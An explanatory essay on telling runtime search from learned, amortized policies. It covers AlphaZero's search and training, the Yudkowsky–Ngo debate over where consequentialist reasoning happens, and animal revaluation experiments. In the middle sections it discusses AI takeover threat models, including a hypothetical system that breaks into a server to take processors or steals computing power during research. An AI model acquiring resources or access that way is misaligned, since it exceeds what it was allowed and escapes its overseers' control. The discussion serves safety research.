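# Off-distribution generalization as a test of whether a system searches at runtime or runs a learned policy

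## How does a learned policy differ from a system that searches when it acts?

An artificial system can choose good actions in two ways. In runtime search, it generates candidate actions, forecasts where each one leads, and takes the one with the best forecast, as a chess engine does when it calculates lines of play before each move. Alternatively, it can apply a mapping from situations to actions that it learned in training, without forecasting anything when it acts. This mapping is called an amortized policy because the work of finding good actions was done in advance.

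In situations close to the training ones, the two can behave identically, so good behavior alone doesn't reveal which of them produced it. Off-distribution generalization, meaning performance in situations unlike those of training, looks like a way to separate them: a system that works out consequences afresh ought to cope with novelty better than a stored mapping can. Whether it does is an empirical matter. The answer bears on a dispute in AI safety about where consequentialist reasoning takes place, in the trained system or in the process that trained it. (Consequentialist reasoning here means choosing an action because of a forecast that it leads to a preferred outcome. The ethical theory of the same name is a separate subject.)

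### Direct and amortized optimization

AI safety writers took much of their vocabulary for this contrast from Beren Millidge, who set it out in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company of that name. A direct optimizer takes a single input and spends computation on finding the best answer to that input. Call the input $x$, a candidate answer $y$, and the cost of giving that answer to that input $f(y; x)$. The direct optimizer then computes

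$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x).$$

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses this notation, with a robot as its running example. In that example, $x$ is the current angles and velocities of the joints, $y$ is the set of torques to apply, and $f$ is low when those torques serve the robot's task. Every new $x$ is a new problem that the solver works out from scratch.

An amortized optimizer never solves the problem for the new $x$ at all. Its designers first collect a dataset $D$ of inputs paired with good answers, and then fit one function $\hat{y}_{\phi}$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, to the whole collection:

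$$\phi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{\star})\sim D}\big[L\big(y^{\star}, \hat{y}_{\phi}(x)\big)\big].$$

$L$ measures how far the function's output is from the good answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The direct optimizer minimizes over possible answers every time it acts. The amortized optimizer minimized over possible parameters during training, so when it acts it only evaluates $\hat{y}_{\phi}(x)$. That evaluation need not involve the cost $f$.

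To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses. Amos traces the technical sense of the word to variational inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating hidden quantities from data. The exact probabilities of the hidden quantity behind a data point are usually too hard to compute, so the statistician picks a simple family of distributions and tunes its parameters to fit as closely as possible. Doing that from scratch for each data point is slow. Around 2014, several groups instead trained a network to output the tuned parameters directly, so that the work done in training could be reused for any number of fast estimates later. In one of Amos's examples, a model of handwritten digits, the trained network handled a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The broader phrase "amortized optimization" owes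 something to Rui Shu, who encouraged others to use it in a 2017 blog post, *amortized optimization*, and Amos builds on Shu's definition.

Millidge wrote both objectives for the variational case only. The direct one minimizes a divergence between $q(\theta; x)$, the simple distribution, and $p(x,\theta)$, the joint probability of the data and the hidden quantity. A commenter objected that the comparison should be with $p(\theta \mid x)$, the probability of the hidden quantity given the data, and that the amortized formula confused the function's parameters with its outputs. The first objection matters less than it seems to, because the two versions differ by a term that depends only on the data and so are minimized by the same $q$. The second objection was correct, and the general forms above follow the commenter's correction.

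### One move of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, contains both kinds of optimization, and a single move shows how they fit together. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

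$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_{\theta}(s).$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for each possible move. The number $v$ estimates the final result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Earlier versions used a separate network for each, and the two outputs are still called the policy network and the value network. Both are amortized, meaning that the network computes them in one pass without lookahead.

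The search that follows is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree, the program stores several statistics. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list them in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken the move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through it. $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability that the policy network gave to the move.

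One simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \cdot P(s,a).$$

This is the PUCT rule, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits to a 2011 paper by Rosin. $N(s)$ is the total number of visits so far to all moves from $s$. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of exploration relative to the values found so far (in a later refinement, it grows slowly with the number of visits). $U$ is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and shrinks as the move is visited more, until $Q$ determines the choice.

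Suppose $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 79 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80, or 0.175. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05, so its score is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The next simulation goes to B, although the network rated A six times as likely and A has the higher average value.

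The walk ends when it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. Its $\mathbf{p}$ supplies the priors for the new branches, and its $v$ is used instead of playing the game out to the end. In the backup step, the program goes back up the path, adds one visit to every move along it, and updates each average with the new value. If B's fifth visit returned a value of 0.6, its average would rise from 0.05 to 0.16 and the search would keep returning to it. The search can thus overrule the policy network, which gave B a poor prior, because the positions that follow B turned out well.

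AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move during training. In competition, it then played the root move with the most visits. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* follows one such search in a game against the chess engine Stockfish, from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6 but ended up choosing to push a different pawn to d5.

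The search needs the rules of each game to construct the position that follows a move and to score finished games, and DeepMind supplied them. The learned estimates enter the search only as $P$ in the selection rule and $v$ at the leaves. PUCT descends from an older rule, UCT, which has no prior and spreads its exploration evenly. The basic procedure has changed little since. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the same phases and formula for MuZero, a successor that searches inside a learned model of the game instead of one built from the given rules.

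### How training copies the search into the network

After the search, the visit counts at the root form a distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It is usually a much better guide than the $\mathbf{p}$ the search began with. When a game of self-play ends, the program has a $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for every position along the way, plus the result $z$, and it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

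$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the game's result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third, scaled by a constant $c$, keeps the weights from growing too large. The second term is the amortized objective, with positions as inputs and the search's move probabilities as targets. A direct optimizer, the search, generates this dataset, so nobody has to collect it.

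So the policy network is a compressed form of search. For a position like those in training, one pass through the network approximates what 800 simulations would have concluded. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains that the updated network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search then produces better training targets for the network. During self-play, the program also adds random noise to the priors at the root, so the search sometimes tries moves the network had dismissed. AlphaZero played 44 million games this way during its chess training, and the results of those searches shaped its weights.

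AlphaGo Zero's policy network, which was trained to copy its search, plays much worse than the search does. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured both on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about three games in four. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. When it simply played the network's top move, it rated 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search therefore added 2,130 points in ordinary games of Go, with no unfamiliar situations involved.

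There is also no guarantee that each round will improve the policy. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds that training on visit counts is not formally guaranteed to produce a better policy, though it has worked extremely well in practice.

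### Hybrids and the space between

AlphaZero is a hybrid system whose runtime search uses learned policy and value estimates. Most systems that search are now of this type, because search takes a lot of computation. In the 2018 matches, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, yet it won 155 of the thousand games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network made up the difference by steering the search towards promising lines. The pressure to shift computation from runtime to training is even stronger outside board games. Search is harder when actions are continuous, when chance intervenes, or when part of the situation is hidden, and a robot that has to move immediately doesn't have time to build a search tree.

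The distinction is therefore one of degree. In *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a digest of Millidge's post, DragonGod proposes treating direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. AlphaZero's position on it depends on the search budget, the number of simulations per move. With no simulations, only the raw network is left, and as the budget grows, the network's priors matter less. Amos describes a similar adjustment for semi-amortized models. Such a model may learn only a good starting point and then improve its answer by a fixed number of steps on the actual cost function, so more steps mean more direct optimization.

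With a language model, a developer can use either method to pursue the same goal. A commenter on Millidge's post gives the example of a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The developer can use the scores to retrain the language model to give high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortized. The developer can also leave the model unchanged, sample many answers at runtime and keep the one with the best score, which is direct. People seem to mix the methods too. On Millidge's reading of the cognitive science, they act from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and can plan when a task is new and they have energy to spare. They shift between the two depending on the task, whereas a program like AlphaZero uses its learned parts in the same way on every move.

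Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) have an older pair of terms for much the same contrast. Model-free methods learn values or actions directly from experience, while model-based methods use a given or learned model of how the environment responds to simulate what would happen. Millidge maps model-free onto amortized and model-based onto direct. This is right for typical cases but can mislead, because a model-based method may use its model only during training. In Amos's tutorial, for example, a simulated humanoid is controlled by a policy that was trained with a model-based method but maps states to torques at runtime without planning.

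### Distribution shift

Amos's definition of an amortized method includes the probability distribution of the inputs. Training minimizes an average over that distribution, so an input that almost never occurs in it contributes almost nothing to the average. The fitted function will still return an answer for such an input, but nothing in the objective made that answer a good one. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later encounters. It differs from difficulty, since a very hard chess position may be typical of the training games and an easy one may be unlike any of them.

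*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that is a hybrid of the two. It plans its route with an AlphaZero-style search, guided by an amortized part, a network trained on traffic simulations a few years earlier. The street layout has changed since then, and one day the best road is closed. The network's estimates still favor that road. The car starts to search for another way, but the estimates steer the search in the wrong direction for too long, and the car hits a wall.

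Switching to a different game is a far larger shift than closing a road. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an AlphaZero network trained on chess cannot play Go well, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. DeepMind could reuse the search procedure by giving it the new rules, but had to train the weights again from random values. Millidge expected a milder version of this difference to hold quite generally, with amortized systems limited by how well their learned function generalizes and direct ones mainly by computing power.

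## Does training, rather than the trained system, weigh consequences?

Even AlphaZero relies heavily on amortized policies, so some of what looks like foresight in a trained system may be a record of what worked in training. The relocated consequentialism thesis goes further, holding that most of the weighing of consequences happens in training and that the trained system mostly applies the results. It is an answer to people who expect any sufficiently capable AI to reason about consequences for itself.

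### The claim that capable systems must plan

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about that expectation in an online conversation. Yudkowsky thinks that hard problems are fundamentally search problems. Solving one means finding an input that leads, through some model of results, to a high-scoring result. Ngo suggested that systems trained mainly to make predictions could come to understand the world much better than people do and still lack most of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce that understanding without the machinery. He compared it to training a system to drive red cars superbly and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

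Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the debate for the Alignment Newsletter, spelled out the crucial step in emails that Shah and Yudkowsky exchanged that November. A plan that changes the world a great deal has to get past obstacles. The simplest way to make such a plan is to forecast what might happen, look for what could go wrong and search for a route around it, and a long list of shallow heuristics probably won't be enough. Developers who keep selecting for impressive performance will therefore end up selecting for consequentialist reasoning. (Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his main argument, since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions.)

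*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the weaker claim that AIs powerful enough to endanger the world will behave as if they cared about outcomes, whatever goes on inside them. This is compatible with the thesis that training, rather than the trained system, weighs consequences. That thesis conflicts only with the claim that the system itself must reason about consequences when it acts.

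AlphaFold 2 looks like a counterexample to the stronger claim. This DeepMind program predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. It applies a learned function and doesn't choose among actions by forecasting their consequences. If it counts as highly capable (and its errors on some unfamiliar inputs complicate that), then high capability doesn't always require consequentialist reasoning at runtime.

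Yudkowsky could reply, though, as he told Ngo, that doing science usually includes designing experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between two hypotheses. He allowed that an AI working only on observations it had no part in producing wouldn't do this, and might be less dangerous than one doing active science. AlphaFold fits that description, since people choose the protein and decide what to do with the predicted shape. It is good evidence that prediction alone can be very useful to science, but it doesn't make plans, which were the subject of Shah's summary.

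### Pseudoconsequentialism

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, calls a system pseudoconsequentialist if it behaves as if it chose actions for their results but has no explicit model or forecast. Natural selection is the leading example. It is roughly right to say that spiders spin webs because webs catch prey, but nothing predicted that webs would do so. Spiders with DNA for spinning webs left more descendants, and those descendants spin webs too.

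A reinforcement-learning system may also play the video game Pong without representing what would happen if the paddle moved up. It may repeat the kind of move that won last time, which keeps winning because the game stays the same. Likewise, a rat that has learned a maze can reach the food by repeating a series of turns that earlier rewards reinforced. The rat was rewarded because those turns led to food, but it needn't think about where they lead now.

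In all of these cases, past consequences shaped the behavior, and the behavior keeps having those consequences as long as the environment is stable. Arbital points out that a change of environment exposes the difference at once. Natural selection did not respond when people started using birth control. Human DNA still reflects what led to reproduction in the ancestral environment, where sex was more likely to result in pregnancy.

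The archived copy of the Arbital page gives neither an author nor a date, so we can't tell from it whether anyone made this prediction before the evidence came in. A similar idea came up in a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky on September 5, 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI could have a shallow grasp of how to bring things about in the world, much as the language model GPT-3 had a shallow grasp of language. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the AI would have memorized many shallow patterns, and that one could check by giving it an example mildly outside its dataset and watching it fail. Ngo roughly agreed.

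A situation that people regard as new may not be new to a network. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a future model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 meters by 18 meters, but OpenAI's programming model Codex had shown that these two skills are closely related.

Arbital also gives a reason to doubt that the weighing of consequences will be confined to training. Natural selection has no foresight, but it optimized so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do. An AI trained to imitate people could acquire some foresight in the same way, because people make plans and a good enough imitation has to reproduce the planning somehow. Anyone defending the thesis therefore has to explain why training would do most of the weighing itself when it could produce a system that does it.

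### Three advantages of the outer process

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod tried to explain this in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023), a post labeled "thinking out loud". The post is about outer selection processes, such as evolution or neural network training, which select systems by how well they score on some measure. DragonGod distinguishes partial optimization, in which a system plans for particular tasks like a trip or a chess move, from total optimization, in which everything it does is determined by expected effects on fixed final goals. Intelligent systems do partial optimization. Total optimization is far too demanding for them, but DragonGod thinks outer processes can do it, for three reasons.

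Training can use more computing power than the trained system can. Developers train a model in a huge data center, but the trained model has to be cheap enough to run at a profit, sometimes on a customer's own device. Developers even train small models for longer than would otherwise be efficient in order to save on running costs. Evolution, similarly, can draw on every member of a population over many generations.

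Outer processes also have more time. A robot or a self-driving car has to act within a fraction of a second, while a training run can last for months.

The most interesting reason is that the outer process has an easier problem. A system that plans must predict the results of actions it hasn't taken, and small errors grow until its predictions are useless. An outer process can work from the actual results. DragonGod's example is a child who stubs a toe. To avoid this by reasoning about reproductive success, the child would have to predict how a sore toe affects its chances of having children decades later. The child doesn't need to make that prediction, because selection has already favored creatures that feel pain and avoid it. The transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky contains a similar remark, that natural selection reasons consequentially only "by depending on the actual consequences".

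DragonGod concludes that much of the weighing of consequences happens during selection, before a system acts, so the system doesn't have to do it. DragonGod adds that anyone who treats intelligent systems as pure direct optimizers will make important mistakes about how they behave off-distribution.

One commenter objected that "work done" was a poor measure because it rewards waste, and DragonGod suggested counting bits of selection instead. Evolution looks even weaker by that measure. If only one organism in $2^n$ survives to reproduce, selection has supplied $n$ bits in that generation. The thread's generous guesses were 1 bit for child mortality, 26.5 bits for picking the best of 100 million sperm, and about 10 bits for a world in which a few men father nearly all the children. One commenter doubled the total to 75 bits to allow for omissions, and noted that when a programmer writes a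 thousand lines of code, every line contains more selection than that. Another replied that the bits aren't comparable, because natural selection tests whole organisms in a complex world, and no programmer can do 75 bits of selection in a day on which designs for a mind produce intelligence. This seems right, but then counting bits can't settle how much of the work happened where.

A stronger objection to the proposed test is that a system might use learned heuristics for familiar work and plan only when a situation is new. One commenter expected the real disagreement to be over self-improvement, since a system might at some point replace its learned heuristics with the ability to optimize in real time. After talking to DragonGod, the commenter accepted that explicit thought is slow and that a powerful AI would use heuristics for most decisions, except in novel situations, where explicit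 thought works best. If so, success on a new task would show that the system can plan, but it would be little evidence of how the system makes its ordinary decisions.

DragonGod granted in a footnote that the thesis is less true of humans, who no longer live in the environment they evolved for, though cultural selection may be another outer process. DragonGod was dissatisfied with the post but thought it had a kernel of insight, which is that planning takes a lot of computation, so systems will do little of it wherever a simpler habit works. That is no reason to think they can't plan when a habit fails.

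### Millidge's prediction

In a post for Conjecture, Millidge argues that an amortized agent is limited by how well its learned function generalizes, because reward served only to update that function during training. In a new situation, the agent extends the behavior that reward previously reinforced rather than trying to get reward. A direct optimizer with enough computing power, by contrast, can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior.

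Direct and amortized optimizers should also respond differently to more resources. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution to its problem, while an amortized one finds the best possible estimate of which answers its dataset would contain. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contained no such book but did contain people's speculation about what one might say, so a better model of the data would produce more faithful speculation. For the same reason, Millidge expects amortized agents to behave in new situations much as they did before, and thinks developers could in principle work out the limits of that behavior before releasing them.

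Millidge points out a gap in this argument. For some problems, the best way to produce the right answer may be to work it out at runtime, so training could build a direct optimizer inside the learned function. Millidge thought this would be difficult in networks with a fixed number of steps and no loops, but was quite unsure. If training did this, people would underestimate how well the system generalizes.

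The prediction is also too easy to satisfy. Few people would dispute that current networks can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training. And a defender can explain any result on a strange input by saying that the network's stored function did or didn't generalize that far. To make the prediction testable, its defenders need to specify in advance which changes a stored function should fail on.

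### A definition of agency that includes training

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, made the idea of a changed environment formal. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The mouse gets the cheese after choosing right if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead:

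$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

Choosing left gives 0.3, so the mouse should go right. Now suppose an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going right then yields only 0.3, so the mouse should switch to left. It should also switch if worse ice lowers $p$ to 0.25 while the cheese stays where it was.

A change of behavior isn't sufficient, because the mouse might be responding to the cheese for some unrelated reason. So Kenton and colleagues add a check in which the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese, its policy should then stop responding to where the cheese is. The definition also excludes accidents, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't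 have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

Most policies learned by reinforcement also fail the test. After training, the policy is frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

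This supports the relocated consequentialism thesis only up to a point, because the verdict depends on where the modeler draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision is relative to the variables in the model. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent, but the thermostat itself still switches the heater on and off.

The definition concerns whether a policy would adapt, not how the system makes its choices. A person who hasn't heard that a bridge is closed may carefully plan a route over it. The plan fails because their information is out of date, but they still planned. A frozen network that plans with a learned model of the world could fail in the same way. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, would meet the definition without retraining if someone gave it new rules, because it would calculate different lines of play and choose different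 moves.

Training does not necessarily involve forecasting either. In the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, the system acts, and an update based on the results makes successful actions more likely. By Arbital's standard, this is pseudoconsequentialism again. AlphaZero's training is an exception because it runs a search before every move. The thesis is therefore best read as saying that training weighs consequences in the sense that actual results determine which policy training selects.

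### Does the location matter for safety?

Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that whether training or the trained system weighs consequences matters much less than people hope. Shah had summarized Ngo as saying that narrow AI systems might do better alignment research than humans without making long-term plans in the real world, and so could be safe. In the email exchange, Yudkowsky answered that such systems would be dangerous because of the power of the work they did, however they did it. He argued that if gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, can produce that work, then gradient descent has become capable of lethally dangerous work. He made the same objection to a system that states plans and leaves humans to carry them out, because plans powerful enough to save the world would themselves be dangerous.

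This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a stored policy is safe because it is stored, since instructions for a weapon work equally well whether a system searched for them or learned them. It is a weaker reason to ignore the difference between a stored policy and a planner. The two may do the same work on familiar tasks but behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about what it will do in situations it wasn't trained for. Yudkowsky had drawn a related distinction in September. He observed that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with MuZero, and he expected the AI that kills people to be one that becomes more dangerous when someone turns up a dial.

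Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning is a major thing to fear, but he thought heuristics would gradually become less shallow until they amounted to the plans Yudkowsky had in mind. On Shah's reading, Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

### Habits that add up to planning

The fullest defense of Shah's gradual picture is in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two people who disagree about it. One of them, Matt, argues that a system can become capable by amortizing more and more useful kinds of computation, until its habits combine into behavior that looks like planning. Such a system might look ahead to choose its chess moves but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It might also know how to break into a server and take control of the processors there, without ever using that knowledge when it plans a research project. On this view, how much a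 system knows is a separate question from how much of that knowledge it uses to pursue goals.

The other participant replies that research would teach a system to connect them. Any long project involves noticing gaps in one's knowledge and finding ways to fill them, in thousands of different contexts. A system that has learned to do this well enough to make discoveries will probably also do it when it runs short of processors. The participant estimates that a novel six-month project would include more than ten steps that are further from the training data than stealing some computing power is.

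Matt answers with a failure of language models called the reversal curse. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, may fail to name Cruise when asked who her son is. If a system's knowledge depends that much on how a question is asked, its habit of looking for useful knowledge might be just as patchy. His opponent grants that some facts are harder to retrieve than others, but thinks the habit of looking is general enough to persist despite this.

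They come closest to a test when they discuss what the opponent calls robust planning, which still works when totally new obstacles appear. Stored solutions are least useful against such obstacles. The opponent counts any algorithm that can plan this way as consequentialist, whatever its parts. But to recognize such an algorithm, an observer would have to see the system overcome a diverse set of obstacles and know enough about its history to be sure it wasn't repeating something it had learned.

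*Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives a simple case comparable to Arbital's rat in the maze. A rat has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it for food when a note sounds. An experimenter then moves the rat back so that the lever is six steps away. If the rat takes three steps and paws the air, it was replaying a sequence. If it walks all the way and presses the lever, it makes sense to describe it as aiming for the food. Even then, it may have learned a more general habit, such as "go to the lever and push", without forecasting anything.

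The same essay separates planning from having lasting goals. An AI assistant might plan how to get its user to a meeting next Thursday, and in another conversation plan how to investigate a scientific question, without wanting any particular state of the world across both. Each plan would involve forecasts, but the prompt would supply the goal. Stories in which an AI schemes against people usually also require preferences about outcomes that stay the same across contexts and reach beyond the current task. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise argues that developers don't need to build AIs with long-term consequentialist motivations. So even if the relocated consequentialism thesis is false, and trained systems do a lot of their own planning, it doesn't follow that they have a fixed goal of their own.

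The thesis predicts that as situations become less like those in training, a system that searches at runtime will keep more of its ability than one that runs a learned policy, which will do well only as far as its learned function generalizes.

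## What kind of change would tell a stored policy from a planner?

A situation can differ from training in several ways, and a stored policy may handle some of these differences as well as a planner does. Psychologists faced this problem with rats long before chess networks existed. Arbital's rat repeated a series of learned turns, but another rat might run the same maze by remembering where things are and working out a route.

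### Blocked paths and spoiled food

The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats learn something like a map. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik tested this in a maze with three paths of different lengths from the start to the food, a layout that *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduces for simulated rats. The real rats came to prefer Path 1, the shortest, and to take Path 2 when a barrier closed Path 1. The experimenters then moved the barrier to the last stretch, which the two paths shared. A rat following its learned order of preference would back out of Path 1 and try Path 2, which was now blocked too. Most of the rats took Path 3, the longest, instead.

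*Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015) describes finding a way around a blocked route as a problem that all mobile animals face. Tolman and Honzik's version is a good test because habit and foresight would lead the rat down different paths, so its choice is evidence of which one it used.

Tolman's most famous maze is weaker evidence. In the Sunburst experiment of 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered a fan of 18 new paths. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and no other path attracted more than 9. But the only light in the room came from a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have chosen that path by heading for the light.

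Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments of this design from 13 studies. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, and in 32% they favored paths next to the one they had trained on. Some of the successful replications used human subjects, who steered largely by a visual cue. The lamp probably doesn't explain the original result, since animals in later experiments rarely followed it. Duvelle and Grieves found no other flaw that explains the result either. Even so, a shortcut is poor evidence of a map if a simple learned cue points the same way.

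An experimenter can avoid this problem by leaving the surroundings alone and changing how much the animal wants the outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the lever's food and the others averse to the free food, by pairing that food with an injection that caused illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

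The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less. Pressing had never made them ill, and the lever gave them no food during the test, so they couldn't have learned to press less from a bad result. They must have connected the lever with a food they no longer wanted. We can tell from the other group that illness alone hadn't put the rats off pressing, and a later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

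Psychologists call behavior that passes this test goal-directed and behavior that fails it a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that goal-directed actions can become habits with enough practice. But Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. The 2-day rats are unlikely to have formed a strong habit. Perhaps they hadn't yet learned what the lever was for. A failed test can therefore reflect too little learning as well as too much, and the result applies only to the stage of training at which the experimenter ran the test.

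### Swapping the payoffs and swapping the links

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) sort Tolman's experiments by what the experimenter changed. Moving or spoiling the food changes the rewards, while adding a barrier changes the transitions, meaning which states lead to which. Testing how a subject responds is called reward revaluation in the first case and transition revaluation in the second.

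Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on both, using a small task. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which pays 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which pays 1. People who have seen both sequences prefer to start from state 1.

The experimenters then change a later part of the task and let people see the change by starting them at states 3 and 4. In reward revaluation, they swap the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives 10. In transition revaluation, they keep the original rewards and swap the links, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. After either change, state 2 is the better start, but people have to choose between states 1 and 2 without having revisited them. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have therefore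 traditionally taken success in both conditions as a sign of model-based learning.

A stored policy fails both times. Training left it with a preference for state 1, and nothing that happens at states 3 and 4 changes it, so the policy picks state 1 and gets a reward of 1 instead of 10. A full planner follows the current links from each starting state, adds up the current rewards and picks state 2 both times.

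The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is an intermediate case. Instead of storing how good each state is, the learner stores which states usually follow it. Write $M(s,s')$ for the number of times the learner expects to visit $s'$ after starting from $s$, and $R(s')$ for the payoff there. (The full version gives less weight to later visits, which makes no difference here.) The value of a state is then

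$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

In training, state 1 always led to 5 and never to 6, so $M(1,5) = 1$ and $M(1,6) = 0$. For state 2 it's the other way round. When the payoffs swap, the learner updates $R$ and multiplies again:

$$V(1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 10 = 1, \qquad V(2) = 0 \times 1 + 1 \times 10 = 10.$$

The learner correctly picks state 2, although it never traced a path. When the links swap, it updates its predictions for states 3 and 4, where it observes the change. Its predictions for states 1 and 2 don't change, because it can only correct them by starting from those states again. It still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5, so it computes $V(1) = 10$ and $V(2) = 1$ and wrongly picks state 1.

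Success after a payoff swap is weak evidence of planning. When Russek and colleagues simulated Tolman's mazes, an agent using the successor representation found its way to newly placed food but walked up to a new barrier instead of taking the detour.

A subject could pass both swaps by switching to the other option whenever anything changes. Swapping the payoffs and the links together detects this strategy. State 1 now leads through 3 to 6, where the payoff is 10, so state 1 is again the right choice. The stored policy gets this right by luck, but a subject that always switches gets it wrong, and so does the successor representation, because it takes in the new payoffs but not the new links.

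Suppose a hybrid receives the new links and payoffs but keeps its old values of 10 for state 3 and 1 for state 4. If it searches one step ahead after a link swap, it finds that state 1 leads to state 3 and state 2 leads to state 4, so it picks state 1 because state 3 has the higher stored value. The one-step search is correct, but the stored values still assume the old links. If it searches two steps ahead, it bypasses those values, finds that state 1 leads to a payoff of 1 and state 2 to a payoff of 10, and picks state 2.

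| System | Payoffs swapped | Links swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Successor representation | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| Hybrid, one step of search | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Hybrid, two steps of search | 2 (right) | 2 (right) | 1 (right) |
| Full planner | 2 (right) | 2 (right) | 1 (right) |

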